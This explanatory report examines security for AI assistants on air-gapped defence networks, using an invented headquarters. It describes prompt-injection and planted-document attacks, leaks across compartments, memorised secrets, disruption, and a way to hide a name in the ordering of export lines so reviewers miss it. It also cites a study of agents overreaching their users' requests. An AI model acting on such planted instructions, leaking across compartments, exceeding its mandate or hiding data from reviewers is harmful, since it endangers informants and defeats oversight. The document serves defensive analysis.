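The leak begins when a Harbour analyst asks the assistant to summarise the port's condition for the planners. The search returns the same article, but this time the assistant can also read the informants' reports. Following the hidden text, it adds to the summary that a crane operator on the night shift supplied the news about the berth. The analyst skims the summary and saves it in the planners' folder. Every permission check passes, because the analyst is allowed to read Harbour and write to that folder. Isolation stopped the summary from going straight to the foreign service, but 300 people who aren't cleared to see it now have access to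 it.

The 300 additional readers raise the risk of exposure even if all of them are loyal. If each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of accidentally revealing the crane operator's identity to the foreign service, going from six readers to 306 raises the annual risk from about 0.06% to about 3%. This roughly 50-fold increase requires no breach of the air gap.

A hostile colleague could cause a similar leak without any imported article. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee, Alice, whose assistant drafts a reply to an email from Bob. If the system checks only Alice's permissions, Bob can hide instructions in his email that make the assistant fetch documents he isn't allowed to read and encode their contents in an innocent-looking reply. The Microsoft researchers report that this can succeed even when a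 person reviews both the email and the reply.

They propose that an assistant should use only documents that everyone involved may read, including the recipients. Under that rule, the assistant would have written the planners' summary without opening Harbour. The rule would not have prevented the wrong assessment, because everyone was allowed to read the false article. It also requires the assistant to know who the readers will be, which is difficult when a file is in a folder that more people may be able to read later.

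### Answers more sensitive than their sources

The crane operator's job was in one of the documents, but an assistant can also reveal a secret that no single document contains. Under the US government's rule, as NASA adopted it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that they do not reveal separately. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) mentions a case from 1951 in which public sources alone were enough to reconstruct most of a classified order of battle (a list of military units and how they are organised).

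Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, quotes a 1959 US Atomic Energy Commission bulletin that describes two ways harmless information can become sensitive. Technical data can reveal a secret once somebody connects it with a particular programme, and a full set of shipping records shows how much a plant produces, even though one record shows little. On the supply officer's network, each depot's count of spare engines might be unclassified, but the total for 40 depots could show how long the air force can keep flying.

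Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thought officials often misapplied this idea. He argued that classifying a collection protects nothing if every piece is freely available, because an adversary can assemble the pieces too. Officials should instead have classified at least one of the pieces. But this argument applies only when the compiler adds nothing of substance, as when a clerk lists report titles. An expert who selects and interprets the pieces adds new information. A language model can do both kinds of work for anyone with an account. Quist's objection is also weaker inside a closed network, where colleagues can get pieces that outsiders cannot.

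*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether AI agents notice when somebody is assembling a secret from their separate answers. Each agent held one harmless table, such as customers' names, purchases or insurance claims, and another model questioned the agents in turn. In one example, the combined answers revealed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. Across 119 scenarios, agents that simply reasoned before answering let the questioner obtain the secret in more than 60% of sensitive cases.

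The agents did much better when they shared a record of the questions and any one of them could veto an answer, blocking 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions. Harmless tasks succeeded 66% to 70% of the time, about as often as before. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan in advance, so a curious coworker would probably have less success. But a coworker might put the pieces together by accident, with no suspicious pattern of questions for the agents to notice.

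The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) requires officials to reassess sensitivity whenever somebody joins two data products or develops a new system. This is practical when people plan each combination, but an assistant makes a new one for every question. If it uses five passages at a time, a store of 1,000 passages allows about 8 trillion combinations, too many to review in advance. The organisation must either rate the whole store at the level of its most sensitive plausible combination or check each answer. *Contextual Candour* (2026) takes the second approach. It proposes varying the detail in an answer with the user's authorisation, so a planner might learn that the fleet is short of engines without seeing the number. The system must still work out what each answer gives away, which is the most difficult step.

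### Secrets learned in training

The permission checks on a document store do not carry over to a model trained on the same files, because training mixes their contents into one set of weights with no access list. In German (2026), *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst who has no legitimate reason to read secret agents' reports on Chinese weapons. If the agency trained a model on everything, the analyst could ask it for the agents' names. The problem is real, though Raymond has a commercial interest in raising it because his company prepares documents for searchable libraries, the main alternative to training a model on them.

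Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, measured how often a model repeats such details exactly. Maricato repeatedly asked Pythia-6.9B to continue text from 500 documents in its public training data, each containing a real identifier such as an email address. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact identifier, but not when the opening text came from a different document. An opening of 16 tokens, about a dozen words, was enough. A colleague who has seen similar files is more likely than an outsider to know those words.

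Removing the secrets before training is difficult. In *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024) took 15 internal design documents and treated as secret the name of the program the developers had used to build their software. They removed about 70% of the references to it and trained a small model on the result. The model still named the program. The test mainly shows that partial redaction does not work. It is weak evidence for their warning that models can deduce redacted facts, because five of the documents still contained the name.

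Bhatt and colleagues propose letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data, and Microsoft offers a version of this rule in its Copilot Tuning service. They argue that filters on the model's answers cannot replace the rule, because a filter cannot detect whether an answer came from a document the user is not allowed to see. Under this rule, a model trained on both compartments at the invented headquarters would have no permitted users, because nobody there has access to both. The headquarters would have to train two models or keep the secrets in the document store.

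An air gap does not prevent this, because the question and the answer both stay inside it. It may even make the problem worse if an agency feels safe enough to train a single model on all its data.

### The Army's NGC2 prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a defence technology company, leads the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) quotes an internal memo of 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing."

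According to the memo, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and no log recorded what they did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting review. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's list of the dangers: "insider threats, external attacks, and data spillage". Cutting the platform off from outside networks would mainly have helped against external attacks.

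Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not answer the complaint about who could see what. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

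By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before the Army uses it, which addresses the complaint about unassessed software. Axios does not report a test of whether the platform now stops users from opening data above their clearance. That restriction matters more for an AI assistant, because a soldier with too much access might never come across the wrong file, but an assistant with the same access would search every file it could open for each question.

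### Disruption

Some attackers want to make an AI system slow or useless. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that add delays or flood a system with false alarms until people stop trusting it. Isolation prevents outsiders from overloading the system with requests from the internet, but a planted document can still make the system overload itself.

Suppose a site's chips can handle 2,000 model calls an hour, and staff make 1,500 requests an hour that normally need one call each. If 5% of requests retrieve a document that makes the agent repeat a search 20 times, those 75 requests need 1,500 calls. The total rises to 2,925, nearly 50% more than the site can handle. Limiting each request to five calls would reduce the total to 1,800.

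A security response can also cause disruption. Axios reports that during a recent NGC2 test, monitoring tools quarantined an oddly behaving application before investigators knew whether an attacker had compromised it. That precaution is sensible, but an attacker who can make a useful application look suspicious may be able to get it switched off. The outage could last longer on a closed network, because technicians may have to wait for the next import to get a clean copy.

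### Delayed theft

Many closed networks have approved ways of sending data out. For example, a U.S. Army (2025) policy on cloud services that link networks of different classifications covers transfers in both directions, including from the higher network to the lower one. Reviewers or filters check what leaves, but they look for secrets they can recognise.

Suppose the supply officer's assistant prepares a weekly unclassified order to a supplier, with 20 lines. The lines can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways (20!), so their sequence alone can carry 61 bits. That is enough for a 12-letter name at five bits a letter, even if every line is a genuine request. The attacker would have to plant exact rules for the code, get the model to follow them and obtain a copy of the order. Simple software could block this method by sorting the lines before export, but the wording of a longer document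 offers many other ways to hide a name.

Stealing data through removable media or insiders takes less ingenuity. A planner could photograph the summary that mentions the crane operator, or save it on an infected USB drive. The leak between compartments makes a later theft easier because the thief no longer needs access to Harbour.

Delay protects some secrets better than others. If the ships sail on Thursday, their sailing date is worthless to an attacker who receives it in the following Monday's export, but the crane operator's identity could still get someone arrested years later.

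### Which harms depend on a way out

| Outcome | Does it need a way out? | What an air gap changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong analysis or decision | No | The attacker cannot test the planted text on the real system |
| Disclosure between compartments | No | The secret does not go straight to an outsider |
| Disruption | No | Outsiders cannot flood the system, but repairs may take longer |
| Immediate theft, as in EchoLeak | Yes, a live connection | It fails |
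| Delayed theft | Yes, but an export, a disk or a person is enough | It takes longer and usually yields less |

Removing the outside connection prevents most of the harm only where most of it would have come from data theft. That may be true of an archive of informants' names that a few analysts consult, as long as there is no second compartment the names could leak into and the archive's owners control exports and removable media. It is much less likely to be true of the supply officer's assistant, because its stock figures are soon out of date, while tampering with its answers could send ships to the wrong place.

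## Whether system design can limit the damage

Several designs assume that someone will eventually fool the model. They use ordinary software to control which documents the model reads and which actions its output can trigger, so that a successful attack does less harm.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Arceo and Narsing (2026), of the software company Red Hat, point out in *Securing the Agent* that document search ranks passages by relevance, not by whether the user may read them. The best match for a question can therefore come from someone else's secret file that the user isn't allowed to open. In an example from Federal News Network's commentary, the analyst sees only a summary of the secret document, but the secret has still leaked.

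To prevent this, the organisation can label every passage with its classification and permitted readers, as the commentary recommends. When the supply officer asks a question, the application gets the officer's permissions from the login system and searches only the passages that the officer may read. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, this kind of filter stopped all leaks between customers sharing one system and barely slowed it down.

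*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to apply such rules.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled index | The search skips passages whose labels don't match the user's permissions | Breaks easily if the rules are complex or change often |
| Separate stores | Each compartment has its own index | Duplicates data, and software must merge results from several stores |
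| Filtering after the search | The search returns everything, then software drops forbidden passages | If the filter fails, nothing else keeps a forbidden passage from the model |

Filtering after the search can also make answers worse. If four of the five best passages about a port are in the Harbour compartment from the earlier example, the filter leaves a Convoy planner's assistant with only one.

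Separate stores take up more space as compartments multiply. *Don't Stir the Pot!* (2026) describes the extreme case, a dedicated index for every combination of roles a user might hold. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), and a passage that many of them share has to be stored once for each. The Federal News Network commentary recommends one labelled index for this reason, and because separate stores lose context. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the US Air Force is pursuing a similar approach, multi-level security, which keeps information of different classifications in one system and restricts what each user sees.

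However, a single software fault in a shared index could expose every compartment at once. The main example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is a compromise that combines a labelled index, backed by a second filter, with a separate store for the most restricted material. The invented headquarters could put Harbour in its own store, because the informants' lives may depend on its secrecy, and keep everything else in the labelled index.

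Either arrangement depends on accurate labels. Suppose one passage in 1,000 has the wrong label, and half of those labels are too permissive. In a store of a million passages, 500 would be open to people who shouldn't read them. Staff might never come across those passages by browsing, but an assistant will find any that match a question. *Permit* (2026) lists both misclassification and a model's ability to piece facts together among the ways information gets past access rules.

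### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Information-flow control labels data and passes each label on to anything made from that data. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines information-flow control with Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, so that the model that reads untrusted text cannot act on it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Suppose the supply officer asks the assistant to email one depot's count of spare pumps to the engineering office.

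1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that opens the depot's latest report, extracts the count and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the report.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the report and returns the count. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the count with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from the count inherits this record.
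5. Before the email goes out, a rule written in ordinary code checks the address, the contents and their records, then allows or blocks the message.

If the report contains a hidden instruction to email the stock list to someone else, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only return a value, and the program has no step for a second email. In a subtler attack, the attacker alters the document where the program looks up the engineering office's address. A rule in step 5 could stop this by requiring every address to come from the officer or the official directory. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong count.

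Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with malicious instructions planted in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own rival design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary work on four of the models. Some of the researchers had designed one of the other defences, so neither comparison is fully independent, but both showed the same trade-off.

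Some of that loss is unavoidable. If the officer says "do whatever this message asks", the planning model would have to read the message to write a program, which CaMeL does not allow.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents, each running CaMeL. They asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It got the data from a second agent, whose database contained a planted instruction, and pasted the resulting summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

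The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents separately. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it alone and 0.0% with the new method. Attacks in the benchmark therefore rarely exploited the gap, though an attacker who knew about it could target it. The rules in step 5 might also have blocked the email, but Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched them off.

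Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They report that the planning model had to prepare for so many possible screens that its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without CaMeL.

Attackers could still use false information to control which of its planned branches the program follows. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its program included a step for closing such notices. The supply officer's assistant could have a similar weakness. If its program orders 50 pumps whenever a report shows an empty depot, a false report can trigger the order even if it contains no instructions.

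Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at Norway's defence research establishment, add a check before the program starts. If the organisation requires approval for every order, their software rejects any program without an approval step and returns it to the planning model for repair. Catching the mistake early saves computing power, which is often scarce at a closed site.

### How FIDES uses labels

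Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planning model work one step at a time. Each piece of data has a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything made from two pieces counts as untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

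At the invented headquarters, all 306 people may read the false shipping article, but only six may read the informants' reports. Only those six may therefore read a summary of both, so FIDES would block the assistant from saving it in the planners' folder. An analyst could still copy the text off the screen and save it there, because FIDES checks the assistant's tool calls, not what users do with its answers. To prevent that, the file server would have to enforce the same labels.

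The trust label works much like Biba's low-water mark. Once the planning model has read untrusted text, it can no longer take consequential actions, such as placing an order. FIDES delays this restriction by hiding untrusted text in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without opening. The model may open a variable if it has to, but it then loses access to those actions.

FIDES can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about hidden text. A single "yes" is too short to contain an instruction, so an organisation may decide to let the planning model act on it. But an attacker can still succeed by causing a false answer, such as a "yes" when the question is whether a port's only heavy berth is closed.

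The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and none against either version with label checks. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that more capable models lost less performance under their design, so current models would probably lose less than these two did.

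The security result is less reassuring than it looks. Costa and colleagues labelled data as untrusted if the benchmark's attackers used that type of data, but a real organisation doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from. They also didn't count attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as by forging a pressure limit, without leaking anything or altering the agent's actions.

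FIDES does not prevent indirect leaks either. If an agent contacts a particular shipping firm only when a secret report mentions trouble at a port, the firm can learn something from the contact alone.

### When everything ends up restricted

Labels that only get stricter tend to spread until they block harmless work, a problem known as label creep. For example, an assistant that has read one Harbour report may be unable to send the planners even a list of public holidays. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that in the worst case everything acquires every label, which makes labels useless. It recommends using labels alongside ordinary access limits rather than in place of them.

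In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better arrangement of agents would help. They simulated tasks with 20 tool calls split among five agents. When four of the calls involved sensitive data, routing messages through a central coordinator instead of directly between agents increased the share of calls labeled sensitive by about five percentage points.

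Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, but the organisation has to monitor every link between agents, and connecting them all directly would take 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement eliminated the problem. The simulation did not include a language model, so it shows how labels spread but not how well real agents would work.

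*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs affected an output and removes the labels of the rest. With a small Qwen3 model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and had a miss rate of 3.9% of task runs. That rate might be acceptable for stock counts but not for informants' names.

### Read-only tools, separate accounts and approval

An organisation can avoid much of this complexity by giving the assistant fewer powers. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes an assistant in use at two gas power plants. After an automatic shutdown, the assistant shows engineers which signals could have caused it, and they check measurements to find out which one did. The assistant runs on a single server. It can only advise, so a planted document might send the engineers to the wrong valve but could not make the assistant close one.

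Separate accounts are useful for agents that do need to act. If the supply officer's agent works under the officer's own account, the logs won't show which of them placed an order, and administrators can't suspend the agent without locking out the officer. The agent should have its own account, linked to the officer's, and be allowed to do only what both accounts permit. The officer could then still order engines while the agent could order only filters.

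Human approval can be an unreliable safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately allowed about 40% of these overreaching actions. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action, and allowed about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually approved the action when asked.

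A trained officer might do better, particularly with a few high-stakes orders. But if one reviewer lets through 40% of bad actions, two judging independently would still let through 16%. The real figure would probably be higher, because both would see the same misleading description.

Repeated approval requests make people less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests, especially when short of time. Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions that Google DeepMind expects some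 attackers to try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Information-flow control can reduce how often an agent asks for human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) improved FIDES by telling the planning model the rules in advance, so it could look for a plan that needed no approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the new version completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

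The new version can also ask a person to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving each task, but that approval also covers anything hidden in the email. Kolluri and colleagues assume that reviewers will stop every malicious action they see, which is hard to believe given Yan's results. Their design also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it would not stop a tool supplier from planting instructions in them.

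Human approval is probably best reserved for a small number of irreversible actions. The request should show the recipient, the amount and the source of each detail. Ordinary software should fill these in so that a manipulated model cannot misstate them.

### Detecting attacks without outside help

The operators of a public AI service can notice an attack on one customer and protect the others. A closed site doesn't learn of such attacks until somebody imports a warning, so it relies heavily on its own logs. The Federal News Network commentary recommends recording each question, who asked it, the data retrieved, which model answered and which filters applied. Investigators who discover a false document can then find every answer that used it and warn the people who read those answers.

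Somebody still has to review the alerts. If staff make 1,500 requests an hour and a detector flags 1% of them, an eight-hour shift would produce 120 alerts. At ten minutes each, they would take 20 hours to check, enough to occupy two and a half specialists for the whole shift. A small site might have only one specialist. The site could limit alerts to unusual tool calls and attempts to cross compartments, but it would then miss attacks that only change an answer.

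Decoys need less attention, because nobody has a good reason to touch them. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes software that creates fake credentials tailored to the organisation using them, without an outside connection. The test was small, with 32 decoys per method, and the attackers were simulated. The invented headquarters could adapt the idea by putting a fictitious informant in Harbour. If the informant's name appeared in the planners' folder, something must have leaked. The six analysts would have to know the informant was fake so they didn't rely on the reports. This kind of decoy would not detect a false article about a berth.

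### Published tests of air-gapped assistants

*Design and Evaluation of a Secure Air-Gapped LLM-Based Intelligence Analysis Framework* describes a system that combines several of these measures. Its model, which has roughly 400 billion parameters, runs offline and answers only from documents that pass access controls. People check its work, and nobody can alter the logs. Document search reduced the system's hallucination rate, a measure of invented content, from 38.7% to 12.2%.

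The abstract reports no test against attackers. The improvement shows that the model invents less when it has documents to rely on, so a false document could also influence its answers more. A reviewer who compares an answer with its source may not catch the error, because the two would match.

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a pilot with image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. The pilot compared people with AI on a test of military doctrine and measured the analysts' workload when they wrote reports by hand. Both measurements concern usefulness, not security. The strongest security results for system designs still come from simulated offices rather than closed networks.

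### False content with correct labels

The shipping article at the invented headquarters could be accurately labeled as unverified, taken from a public website and open to everyone. With that label, FIDES would stop the assistant from redirecting the ships by itself, but the officer could still read the assistant's answer, believe it and redirect the ships.

The label can also disappear, as when a depot clerk pastes a supplier's text into a report. If a planner copies the article's claim into a staff memo, the assistant may treat the claim as trusted and act on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same failure between agents, except that here a person passes on the text.

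It would help to show the source beside the answer and to require two independent sources before anyone moves a ship. A determined attacker could still publish two articles. The best evidence against the article is in Harbour, which the officer is not allowed to read. The headquarters could let planners send a claim to the Harbour analysts, who would reply only "no objection" or "don't rely on this". Even that reply reveals that Harbour has information about the port, so an analyst would have to judge each time whether correcting the error was worth the risk to the informant.

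## Security rules for defence and intelligence networks

Before anyone at the invented headquarters could use its assistant, an official would have to approve the system and accept any remaining risk, as the US Department of Defense (DoD) requires for all its computer systems. The second version of the department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, issued in July 2025, explains how this approval process applies to AI (DoD, 2025). The guide cites binding policies where they exist, but most of it is advice, and each part of the department can choose which suggestions to follow.

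### How a defence AI system gets approved

An authorisation boundary encloses the components that will operate as one system, and an official approves everything inside it. DoD divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer" of servers, storage, networks and security software. Only the infrastructure layer needs its own authorisation to operate, but someone must also supply evidence about the model's security.

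For the supply officer's assistant, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The system's owners rate how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do.
2. They choose controls to match. A control is a specific safeguard, such as giving each account only the permissions it needs.
3. Engineers install the controls, scan the servers for known flaws and fix what they find.
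4. A separate process called "Assess Only" produces evidence about the model, including its source, its training background, its software components and its results in scans and tests.
5. An assessor reviews all the evidence. The official then approves the system, refuses, or approves it on condition that staff fix the remaining flaws.
6. Staff monitor the system and review its controls at least once a year.

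DoD acknowledges that there is no standard for how much evidence about a model is enough. The official should consider test results when making the decision but isn't responsible for the model's performance. This division of responsibility makes sense when a model is merely slow or clumsy, but it is awkward when sabotage causes a wrong answer, because the result looks just like an ordinary performance problem. For example, a false article could make the assistant say that a berth will close.

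### Changing what is inside the boundary

Adding a model to an authorised system typically doesn't require a new full authorisation, which often takes months. Staff must still check that the model brings no unacceptable risk and add the evidence to the system's file. The authorising official can require a new authorisation if the risk has changed.

The drawback is that models differ in ways a boundary doesn't show. When Rall and colleagues hid an instruction on a web page, Grok 4 usually leaked the secret code and several other models never did. A site that replaced one of those models with Grok 4 would become much easier to attack, even though its servers and accounts stayed the same and a vulnerability scanner would find nothing new. The official would know about the added risk only if somebody had tested the new model for it.

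The guide has no similar advice on adding a document store or a tool. But DoD requires a security agreement before an AI system interacts with a system outside its boundary, which would cover a live connection to a news database. The agreement sets out how the two systems connect and who has authority over the exchange, but not whether the articles are true.

DoD also leaves zero trust out of the guide, reasoning that it protects data whether or not AI is involved. That is true of checks on users and devices, but they don't cover whoever wrote the text a model reads. The guide tells teams that handle compartmented intelligence to follow existing policies, but otherwise doesn't distinguish between classification levels. A team on an isolated Secret network therefore gets much the same advice about AI as a team on an unclassified one. The guide mentions air-gapping only as an option for training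 environments.

### What Appendix B covers

Appendix B matches threats to controls for each stage of a system's life. It is strongest on training, where it describes attackers who add data to a training set, change its labels or alter the model itself, and warns that the resulting backdoor may be hard to detect. It also covers supply chains, with controls for checking where a component came from and whether it is genuine.

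The guide lists 23 threats to a deployed system, including "injection attacks", but doesn't explain whether the term means prompt injection or the older attacks on databases. It never mentions document stores or the tools a model can call. Its closest warning to one about planted documents is that someone might flood a system with junk data to influence its outputs, but a single well-written document, such as a maintenance notice, would not look like a flood.

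DoD recommends the same broad measures, including secure settings, identity checks, encryption and monitoring, against all 23 threats. A depot clerk with a valid account could plant a false report while complying with all of them.

Some of the controls in the appendix would help, though, including security labels and rules on where information may flow, which are the basis of designs like FIDES. Another, called "tainting", means planting data that reveals a leak if it turns up in the wrong place, like the fictitious informant in the Harbour compartment. An official could therefore ask for these protections under the existing guide, but the guide does not connect them to the attacks they would stop.

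### Section 1512 and its deadlines

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress ordered the defence secretary to develop and implement a more specific, department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address seven named threats, some of which the guide's appendix omits.

| Threat in section 1512 | What it means | In Appendix B? |
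|---|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | A model file runs hidden code when somebody loads it | Not by name |
| Model tampering | Someone alters the model | Yes |
| Data leakage | The system reveals protected information | Yes |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Hostile instructions reach the model in its input | Only as "injection attacks" |
| Model extraction | An attacker copies a model by questioning it | Yes |
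| Jailbreak | A user gets a model to ignore its restrictions | Not by name |
| Supply-chain attack | An attacker alters something a supplier provides | Yes |

The law also requires training for staff and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. But its list of seven threats omits poisoned memory, malicious tools and false documents that contain no instructions. The forged pressure limit, for example, doesn't tell the model to do anything, so it isn't a prompt injection. The secretary could still address it in the standards, since the list is a minimum and the standards must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

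Section 1512 also required a review of the department's current practices, with a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. Among other things, the report had to identify gaps in existing security and assess the risks of AI software that staff use without permission.

Neither the policy nor the report appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the law doesn't require the department to publish either document, so it may still have met the deadlines. Three weeks before the August deadline, a commentary in the Washington Examiner described the report as still owed. A software instruction that the department's chief information officer approved on 31 August offers an indirect clue about the policy. It refers to the tailoring guide for AI security requirements, so the guide was still in use more than two months after the new policy was due.

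### Section 1513 and contractors

In section 1513, the United States Congress ordered a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The framework covers insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take a similar step, to require contractors to follow it. The strictest requirements, for the most capable AI, should give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

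The act set a deadline for a progress update to Congress, but not for finishing the framework. The update is due by 16 June 2026, according to *The NDAA* by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They expect the department to favour speed when it weighs the cost of security rules, and they urge Congress to check that the department gives real attention to risks like tampering.

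Even a strict framework would have a gap for open-weight models, because it binds companies through their contracts. If an agency downloads a free model from a developer that has no contract with the department, the framework would not bind the developer. The agency itself would have to check the model for backdoors, using the limited methods available.

Congress wants the secretary to build the framework as an extension of existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect the government's unclassified information. CMMC's second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have brought in outside assessors, but the department suspended it in July.

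While the suspension lasts, contractors assess themselves and the government inspects some of them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half of about 1,100 responses to a consultation supported a pause and some reform. The outside assessors asked how the department would now prove that its suppliers follow the rules. Davies wants to replace occasional checks with continuous ones, which would suit AI products that change every few months.

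CMMC would be an incomplete basis for AI security even if fully implemented. The standard behind it, NIST Special Publication 800-171, is meant to keep government information confidential on contractors' networks. A contractor could keep this information confidential and still deliver a model that it had unknowingly trained on poisoned documents. Davies made a similar complaint about factories, telling a cyber security conference that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a production line.

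### Model assessments and next year's act

A third provision, section 1533, requires the department to assess its major AI systems against a common standard. Basumallik and colleagues note that the standard isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments aren't due until January 2028. A platform that changed its model every three months would go through eight models between the act's passage and January 2028.

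The assessments are required only for systems with at least 500 users a year. The invented headquarters has 306 people in its two compartments, so its assistant would be exempt, although a leak there could get an informant killed. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same concern more generally, noting that small groups may use the most powerful systems for the most serious work.

A May 2026 subcommittee version of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would add to these rules. It included a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could be especially useful to closed sites, where staff otherwise learn about attacks elsewhere late or not at all. It also included a framework for quickly approving and deploying new models on the department's shared AI platforms, and a plan to modernise Top Secret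 networks, including their computing power for AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' later *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a pilot programme for automated "data security posture management" in AI systems. Such software identifies where sensitive data is stored and who can access it. It might have discovered that a search account could read both Harbour and Convoy, but it would not flag a false article that everyone is allowed to read. The bill had not yet passed, and a pilot would create no general duty.

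Senators from both parties have proposed separate legislation on the largest AI contractors. The bill would create new reporting requirements, but the accompanying guidance would be voluntary, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### Banned foreign models

The 2026 act also bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek, as Basumallik and colleagues mention in passing. The ban is one of the few binding rules on which model an agency may choose. It excludes suppliers that a rival government might be able to pressure, without requiring anyone to find a backdoor first.

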